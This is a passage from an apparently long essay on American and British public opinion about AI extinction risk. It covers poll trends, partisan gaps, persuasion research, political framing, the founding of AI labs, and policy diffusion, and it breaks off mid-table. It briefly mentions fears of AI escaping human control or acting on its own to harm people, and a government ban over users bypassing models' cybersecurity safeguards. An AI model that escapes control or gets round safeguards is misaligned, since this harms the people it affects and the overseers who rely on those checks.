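Insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, and said that dozens of them had sounded more and more worried for months. They do have information that outsiders lack, but they also work long hours among people who share their expectations. Lambert does not doubt that Coxon means what he says, but he says that staff at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Legislators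 can respond usefully to a sincere insider by asking what the insider has seen and then having someone with no stake in the company check it.

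## What the public believes and what changes its mind

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, large majorities of Americans told several polling organisations that they were worried about AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took one of these polls as a sign that the public believed what AI leaders had been saying. To judge whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, we need to know what Americans thought before September. That is difficult because, as Our World in Data, which charts long-run trends, points out, most surveys on AI ask their questions only once.

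### Worry about extinction since 2023

The best series of polls on extinction begins on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November. It had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) then found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

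Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives yearly figures since 2021 for a broader measure, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (%) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | – |
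| 2023 | 52 | 46 in April, 43 in November |
| 2024 | 51 | 36 at the end of the year |
| 2025 | 50 | 37 in March, 43 in June |
| 2026 | 52 in June | – |

General concern rose by 14 points around the time ChatGPT came out and has stayed within two points of that level since. Worry about extinction moved more like attention in Downs's cycle, falling ten points in twenty months and then recovering most of the loss.

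The warnings of 2023 had little visible effect on the second series. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the one-sentence extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all fell between YouGov's April and November polls, and over those months the share of worried Americans dropped by three points. The share might have fallen further without the warnings, and April's 46 percent may have been a temporary high because the poll came so soon after the pause letter. Still, these figures don't support the idea that eminent scientists persuaded the American public that year. The six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is only just larger than chance would usually produce, since each poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of about four points.

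In Pew's surveys, concern among adults under 30 rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026. Among those over 30, nearly all the increase came by 2023.

### How wording moves the figures

In April 2023 YouGov also asked Americans how likely each of nine threats was to wipe out humanity. Nuclear weapons ranked highest, with 70 percent calling them at least somewhat likely to do so. AI ranked near the bottom, at 44 percent. A quarter of respondents gave the same answer about an alien invasion, so some people will apparently agree that almost any threat a pollster lists could end the world.

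Eleven days after the first YouGov poll, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults, partly to check YouGov's results. It estimated that 9 percent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

Part of the difference comes from the word "concerned". A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may be very concerned because the loss would be total, while someone who puts it at one in five may not be worried. YouGov's question counts only the first person as concerned, whereas a question about likelihood would count only the second as seeing a high risk.

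The polls of 2026 vary just as much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, run from 29 May to 3 June, which asked whether extinction from AI was likely. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), offered a scale of risk levels that included "moderate". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a much weaker claim than that AI will end the human race.

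| Poll | Answer counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22 |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 |

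The 63 percent in Politico's poll, which news reports described as about two-thirds, consists of 17 percent who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. A respondent with no firm view could easily have picked "moderate" as the safe answer. On this evidence, perhaps a quarter of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity, and many more won't rule it out.

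They also differ over how it might happen. When Quinnipiac pollsters asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. But people can fear both, and a question that forces a choice hides the overlap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

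### Whether September changed opinion

The cleanest comparison available is a question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the resignation. In late September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the result published on 30 March.

Other figures suggest that Americans had formed their general view of AI before September. In the spring, YouGov's *AI* (2026) found that 75 percent wanted more regulation and 46 percent expected AI's effects on society to be negative, almost the same as the 47 percent who had expected this in June 2025. In May, 71 percent told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research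 institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64 percent thought so, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The two surveys used different methods, so the lower figure does not show that worry fell, but it is hard to reconcile with a surge in worry.

Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported quickly rising concern in a poll from 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from YouGov's British branch, reported a similar trend in the week of the warnings. Politico's question about the destruction of humanity is closer to Coxon's warning than any question about harm in daily life, but there is no earlier result for comparison. The resignation may therefore have changed beliefs about extinction without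 changing the public's general opinion of AI. It certainly influenced Congress, and the members who described sudden public alarm were partly discovering a view that most of their voters already held.

There is less data from outside the United States. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. In the median country 34 percent were, compared with about half of Americans and 16 percent of people in South Korea. People in all these countries could use much the same chatbots, so the systems' capabilities alone cannot explain the differences. In Britain, the 87 percent result that ControlAI's adviser showed to parliamentarians is weak evidence, because a campaign group helped choose the question and few people would say no to it.

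### The gap between the parties

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

This is hard to explain if concern spreads simply because AI systems improve and frighten more people, since conservatives saw the same improvements. Either something reached liberals that did not reach conservatives, or something offset the effect among conservatives.

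The partisan gap in concern about AI seems to be recent. In an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and reasoning, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Early in 2026, when YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned. By late September, the gap on some questions was more than twice as large.

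| Question, 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race, early 2026 | 46 | 37 |
| Advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, September | 70 (Harris voters) | 60 (Trump voters) |
| Development should pause, September | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) |
| AI is developing too fast, September | 76 | 54 |
| The risks of AI are very serious, September | 53 | 29 |

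In these September polls, the parties were closest on the danger of AI destroying humanity or escaping human control. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. The parties differed most on how serious AI's risks are in general and how fast the industry is moving.

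Which party holds power may explain much of this. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people take most of their political views from leaders they trust. The public moves together when the leaders of both parties agree, but the voters who follow politics most closely split along party lines when those leaders disagree. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, under President Biden, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, with President Trump promoting the industry, Republicans were more confident than Democrats.

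Many respondents must have been answering partly as supporters or opponents of the government, since the danger from AI did not change in opposite directions for Republicans and Democrats in those two years. The gap is also a reason to read the autumn's headlines with caution. Some liberals who have come to fear extinction since 2023 may have been persuaded by the argument, while others may distrust an industry close to a president they dislike. The second group could lose interest if a Democratic president embraced the same companies. Both parties still favour regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 59 percent of Americans wanted strict rules because of AI's potential risks, and 25 percent preferred light ones to encourage innovation.

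### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, so about 2 percent thought it likely and listed AI.

Voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a leading issue. About 7 percent of them did (2 out of 27), compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could shift either number by a point or two, but the gap would still be small.

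Some of them probably gave the extinction question little thought. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered another reason, that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. The spring YouGov poll fits this explanation. In that poll, 61 percent of respondents expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Jain compared AI with abortion. Most Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

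Polls that ask people to rate issues one at a time give a very different impression. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about limiting environmental harm and about economic growth. Respondents can rate every issue as important, but naming their top two means leaving out all the others, so the ranking is more useful to legislators who want to know whether votes depend on AI.

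The 6 percent figure predates the resignation by three months, and the autumn's news probably raised it, at least for a while. But voters who cared had no obvious way to act on that concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

More people also worry about advanced AI than think about it regularly. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned, a majority of Americans were concerned about AI's long-term effects on society, but only about half had thought about them regularly. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and had an interest in finding concern, so the lower figure is more credible.

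Jobs are a more immediate worry. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, and Gallup (2026) recorded an increase from 73 to 79 percent in a single year. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was a procession of self-driving trucks on his interstate. Because of findings like these, some advisers tell campaigners to stress near-term harms.

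### The two-step flow

Most people do not read open letters about AI or follow researchers on X. According to the two-step flow theory of communication, ideas pass from the media to a minority of attentive people, called opinion leaders, who pass them on in conversation. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet proposed the theory in *The People's Choice* (1944), after repeatedly interviewing voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They had expected to find that radio and newspapers changed votes, but few voters switched sides, and personal conversations seemed to influence undecided voters more than the media did. The opinion leaders came from every social class and mostly influenced people like themselves.

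Later research corrected the theory by showing that people usually learn of big news directly from the media. Opinion leaders matter more for how people interpret it, much as neighbours did for the Iowa farmers. If this holds for AI, people across a country can learn from a post with 115 million views that a researcher is frightened, but whether they take him seriously will depend on people they trust.

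Opinion leaders now include people with very large audiences. Pew found in 2024 that about a fifth of American adults, and 37 percent of those under 30, regularly got news from influencers on social media. Concern about AI has risen most in that younger group. It is unclear whether influencers contributed to the rise, because young people are also starting careers in a job market that they expect AI to shrink, and polls seldom ask respondents where they heard about a risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast must have reached many people who had never heard of him, but nobody knows how many of them changed their minds.

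Research on other subjects suggests that podcasters and video makers can change people's minds. During the 2024 election campaign, the political scientists Eunji Kim and John Marshall and their colleagues encouraged randomly chosen Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow a few progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for several months, and paid some of them to keep watching. The people they paid moved towards the creators' policy positions. Creators who rarely discussed politics persuaded more people per political video than those who discussed little else, perhaps because viewers trusted them more. A video about AI risk on a science or gaming channel may therefore persuade more people than one on a channel devoted to AI risk.

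Unions can also spread ideas among their members. In *Informed Preferences?* (2017), Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit studied American workers' views on trade and found that unions shifted their members' opinions substantially. Differences in who chose to join explained at most a quarter of the gap between members and non-members. But unions exist to protect jobs and wages, so what they tell members about AI is likely to focus on work.

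Clergy are riskier messengers. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in 2025 that he chose his name partly because of AI. The name recalls the pope who defended workers during the industrial revolution. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li and colleagues, 2016) reports surveys of Americans taken before and after his predecessor, Pope Francis, published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Awareness of the encyclical was not associated with greater concern about climate change overall. Liberals and conservatives who had heard of it were further apart than those who had not, and conservative Catholics who had heard of it thought the pope less credible on climate change. Religious leaders might do better with AI while worry about it still crosses party lines, but the partisan gap suggests that this will not last.

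### What experiments show about persuasion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument with three online experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described present harms such as discrimination, or described benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about each kind of danger.

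Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants worried much more about the present harms, whatever they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Fabrizio Gilardi's conclusion that public debate should not be "either-or".

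This result is the best reason to think that warnings affect the public, because it comes from experiments and YouGov's figures moved little in 2023. But people pay closer attention to a few headlines in a survey than to the same headlines on a phone, and the effect may fade within days. The experiments also don't show whether catastrophe stories keep other stories from reaching readers. Individuals can worry about two things at once, but editors and committees have limited space and time, so they often have to choose.

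Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

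About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

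Three of the middle ranges on the scale were 20 points wide. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had moved up one 20-point range, the mean would have risen 5.2 points. Most of the reported increase therefore amounts to about a third of the audience choosing the next range up.

The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and nobody lowered them, for an average gain of 12 points. The 32 who had heard a great deal gained 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion. Confidence also rose, most of all among the newcomers.

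The survey had no control group, so nobody can say how much the answers would have changed without the talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also give the answer they think he would like, even anonymously. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin had moderated the event, so the people measuring the effect had helped to produce it. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If those who disliked the argument were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported gain overstates the real one.

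The audience was also unusual. It had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent of those surveyed agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before Soares began. In a national poll of voters in July 2023, 70 percent agreed, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. When AI researchers were asked a similar question about probability in 2023, their median estimate was 5 percent, although they were not told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including that one event cannot show what other speakers or audiences would do.

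An audience like this one matters mainly because of the two-step flow. People who attend public lectures on AI are likely to be the ones whose friends ask them about it, so a small change in their opinions could spread. To find out whether it did, Kestin and Soares would have needed to survey them again some months later and ask whether they had discussed the talk with anyone. They could also easily have arranged a control group by picking half the audience at random to answer the second survey before the talk, then comparing their answers with the other half's answers afterwards.

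## How the message changes as it spreads

Someone who tells her friends about a lecture on AI risk will leave out the parts she did not follow and add what already worried her. Early diffusion researchers treated adoption as copying, and Rogers came to think this was a mistake. He used the term re-invention for the degree to which people change an innovation as they adopt and use it. Rice and Rogers (1980), in *Re-invention in the innovation process*, studied Dial-A-Ride, a service in which small buses on flexible routes feed passengers into the regular bus network. They classified the influences on such changes by whether the change was intentional and by where it came from.

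Rogers concluded that people re-invent an innovation more when it is complex or a general idea with many applications, and that re-invention helps it spread faster and last longer. The claim that AI could escape human control is hard to follow and very general, so his findings suggest that it will change a lot as it spreads. But unlike a town that redesigns Dial-A-Ride and still gets a bus service, a politician who rewords a warning about loss of control may end up warning about something else and asking for different measures.

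### Who uses which frame

In Washington, politicians have used rivalry with China both to pass on the warning that people could lose control of AI and to dismiss it. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, opened it with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi wanted nobody to release advanced AI, American or Chinese, before knowing that it was safe. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had scared many of his colleagues.

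President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the United States must not lose the race. A day earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that AI endangered China and singled out the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

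*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to give up domestic regulation. Its examples include Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and Chuck Schumer, who in June 2023 called innovation "our north star". Max Tegmark told the Washington Examiner during Biden's presidency that industry lobbyists were steering the debate towards China. In the Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he also recalled trying to raise superintelligence at a forum, where a fellow speaker advised against it. His claim about lobbyists is a campaigner's description of his opponents, but the forum exchange suggests that people on his own side also changed the subject.

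The Trump administration has taken the risk of cyberattacks more seriously than loss of control. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that in June 2026 the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. The government relied on export control law, since the country had no law on AI safety. Three months later Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, but the ban was close to what people with that fear want, which is for a government to decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to use.

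Republicans who distrust technology companies have their own versions of the concern. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that it could let technology companies go on exploiting children. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on the grounds of states' rights and refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films. Her words appear in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection by the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

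That September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a conservative conference that the AI revolution was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installing a rich elite. The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* tested statements about AI on American voters, and Hawley's passage was one of the two with the highest net agreement. Voters split almost evenly on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

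Bernie Sanders attacks the same elite from the left. On 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, his Senate office announced his superintelligence ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", a phrase that links corporate power to loss of control. His speech in early December added jobs, privacy, democracy, cyberattacks and children's emotional well-being, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 15 September that Bannon agrees with Sanders that Washington is moving too slowly.

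Suspicion of AI companies can also be used to argue against regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by accusing him of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals.

### Whether Congress takes its frames from the public

Quotations like these cannot show how common a frame is or where politicians got it. To study this, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to count messages about ethics (such as bias, transparency and safety), innovation (such as growth and productivity) and competition with China.

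Public and congressional messages about AI could both rise over three years without either affecting the other. Schiff used statistical models that allow for each group's own trend to check whether Congress posted more than usual in weeks when the public also did. In the table, a busy week for the public is one when its posting is one standard deviation above normal. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

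| Subject of the messages | Congress's average per week | Extra in a busy week for the public | Increase (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4 | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2 | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1 | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 0.733 |

Congress followed the public in its attention to AI in general and to innovation, but had hardly any effect on the public. A second model, which tested whether a surge in messages from one group predicted messages from the others in later weeks, gave much the same results. Schiff found no reliable sign that public discussion of ethics led members of Congress to discuss ethics.

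The share of Congress's AI messages that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Ordinary Twitter users probably did not cause the change in Congress's language. Advocates and experts are more likely to have done so, though Schiff did not test this.

The result for ethics is weaker than it looks. All of Congress sent about two ethics messages a week, so a real influence could easily go undetected, and the data cannot distinguish a 13 percent increase from a 20 percent one. People who used the hashtag in 2017 were also likely to be enthusiastic about the technology. Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about 2026, when the public's worries were much more visible.

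Officials also reshape concerns when they write policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Many opened with broad statements about ethics, but the proposals that followed were mostly about research money, skilled workers and military uses. Where ethical aims led to proposals, officials often justified those proposals by their benefits to industry. For example, they wanted AI to be trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. The British government gave nearly the same reason for making AI safe when it announced its taskforce in April 2023.

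### Whether concrete harms work better than extinction

Some people who worry about extinction now advise campaigners to talk about other things. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no lasting public movement. They say this is because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the one-sentence statement of May 2023, then stayed low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

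On 20 and 21 October 2025, the same researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a form of misuse, scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

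This method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them more reliably than asking people to score each one out of ten. But it measures what people say would persuade them, and even the lowest-ranked message can be persuasive. There is also reason to doubt the top-ranked message, because focus group participants who feared for their jobs tended to think retraining was their own responsibility and rarely saw a political problem. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their psychological explanations in the context of AI.

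A British experiment came closer to measuring action. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The results of both studies weigh against leading with extinction but differ on what should replace it, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm.

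American votes in 2026 support the British result. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November. According to the LessWrong post, more than 800 local groups in 49 states are organising against such projects, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise. Far fewer people have acted out of concern about extinction.

Coxon's post about extinction reached a far larger audience than any earlier resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues had expected bold warnings to catch attention and then fade. So far their prediction holds up fairly well for the public, whose general opinion of AI changed little that month, but less well for legislators, whom they did not test. Dozens of members of Congress responded to Coxon within days, and about half of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI met signed a statement that opens with extinction.

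The break-in at Hugging Face shows another problem with the advice, which contrasts concrete harms with extinction even though loss of control can also be concrete. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans before and after the details became known. In July, the moderators told participants to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced it with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

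The researchers also changed other parts of the script and published no figures for the effect, so it is unclear how much of it came from the break-in. Still, the effect fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about extinction, that people struggle to accept a danger without precedent, because by August 2026 the break-in had provided one. The July result also suggests that ControlAI's practice of opening with famous signatories may work better on parliamentarians than it would on conservative voters.

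### Support for the wrong measures

Campaigners who win support for reducing AI risk by talking about other issues may get policies that address only those issues. A town that blocks a data centre may only send it to another town. Anger about job losses could lead to payments for workers, and concern for children could lead to age limits on chatbots, but neither would help anyone control a more capable system. According to the LessWrong post, Trump and Sanders both proposed in June 2026 that the public should own shares in AI companies. That might spread the profits, but it would also give voters a reason to want the companies to grow faster.

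Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at "shallow interventions". They hope for spillover, in which a law passed in response to one harm also guards against others. A government that responds to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would have much of what it needs to deal with more dangerous systems. The LessWrong post cites as a precedent the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who killed herself after seeing material about self-harm on Instagram. Her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave platforms duties well beyond that one harm. The post describes the overlap with advanced AI as the least proven part of the argument.

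Engagious found that its participants backed six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted the specific rules. If voters elsewhere respond the same way, people who care about jobs or children will accept safety rules when offered them, and the risk of passing the wrong measures depends mostly on which bills politicians write.

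### How the concern helped to found AI companies

I. J. Good's hopes for an ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile enough to stay under control. Several people who took this problem seriously decided they should build the machine themselves. In their version of the warning, somebody would create very powerful AI anyway, so careful people had better do it first. This was probably the most consequential change to the message, and the early campaigners had not intended it.

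Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Fear was only part of the motive, since Hassabis mainly wanted to solve intelligence and then use it on other scientific problems. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board.

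In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop it anyway, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They started OpenAI that December as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and help it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

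Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has argued that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe, and that a careful company at the front can push others towards better standards. It says it trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to study it before releasing it publicly.

Critics reply that each company prompted the founding of the next. DeepMind's sale to Google alarmed Altman and Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI, and disagreements inside OpenAI led to Anthropic. Worry about reckless competition had therefore helped create three more competitors. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was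 in a position to know what had influenced OpenAI's founding.

Some of the technical work supports the same conclusion. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass audience. In 2020 an OpenAI team that included future founders of Anthropic showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend far more on both.

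The founders' best defence is that others would have built powerful language models without them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. Companies such as Meta and several in China have since built strong systems of their own. Powerful language models would therefore probably exist by now in any case, but they might not have come as early, since Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT and was in no hurry to release them.

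Employees still give the founders' reason for staying. According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said in September 2026 that developers who fear extinction keep working partly for commercial reasons and partly because they expect more careless rivals to build or use the technology dangerously. Amodei argued in his essay that month that it would not be enough for one company to slow down alone. Sacks replied the next day that companies frightened by their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

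## How AI rules pass from one government to another

Governments that think about regulating AI share Amodei's worry that slowing down unilaterally achieves little. A state with strict rules may drive AI companies to its neighbours, though it may also give the neighbours a text to copy. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one government's choice of a policy affects the choices of others. In this sense, a government adopts a policy when it passes a rule, whatever its members believe.

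### Four ways policies spread

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied how antismoking rules spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four mechanisms. In learning, officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it worked. In competition, they consider how the policy would affect the local economy, given what nearby governments have done. For example, a city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants because diners could drive to the next town. In imitation, officials copy a government they would like to resemble, without looking closely at the results. In coercion, a more powerful government pushes others to act or stops them from acting. The US federal government, for example, got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money.

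Shipan and Volden could not observe officials' thinking, so they used a measurable proxy for each mechanism. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under similar city rules, and competition by the number of people in cities within ten miles that had no such rule. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had a rule, and coercion by whether the state had its own law and whether it barred cities from adding theirs (preemption). They estimated how each of these changed the odds that a city would adopt a rule in a given year.

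| Mechanism | What changed around the city | Odds of adopting, mechanism tested alone | Odds, all four tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | City rules reached another 10 percent of the state's population | 49% higher | 38% higher |
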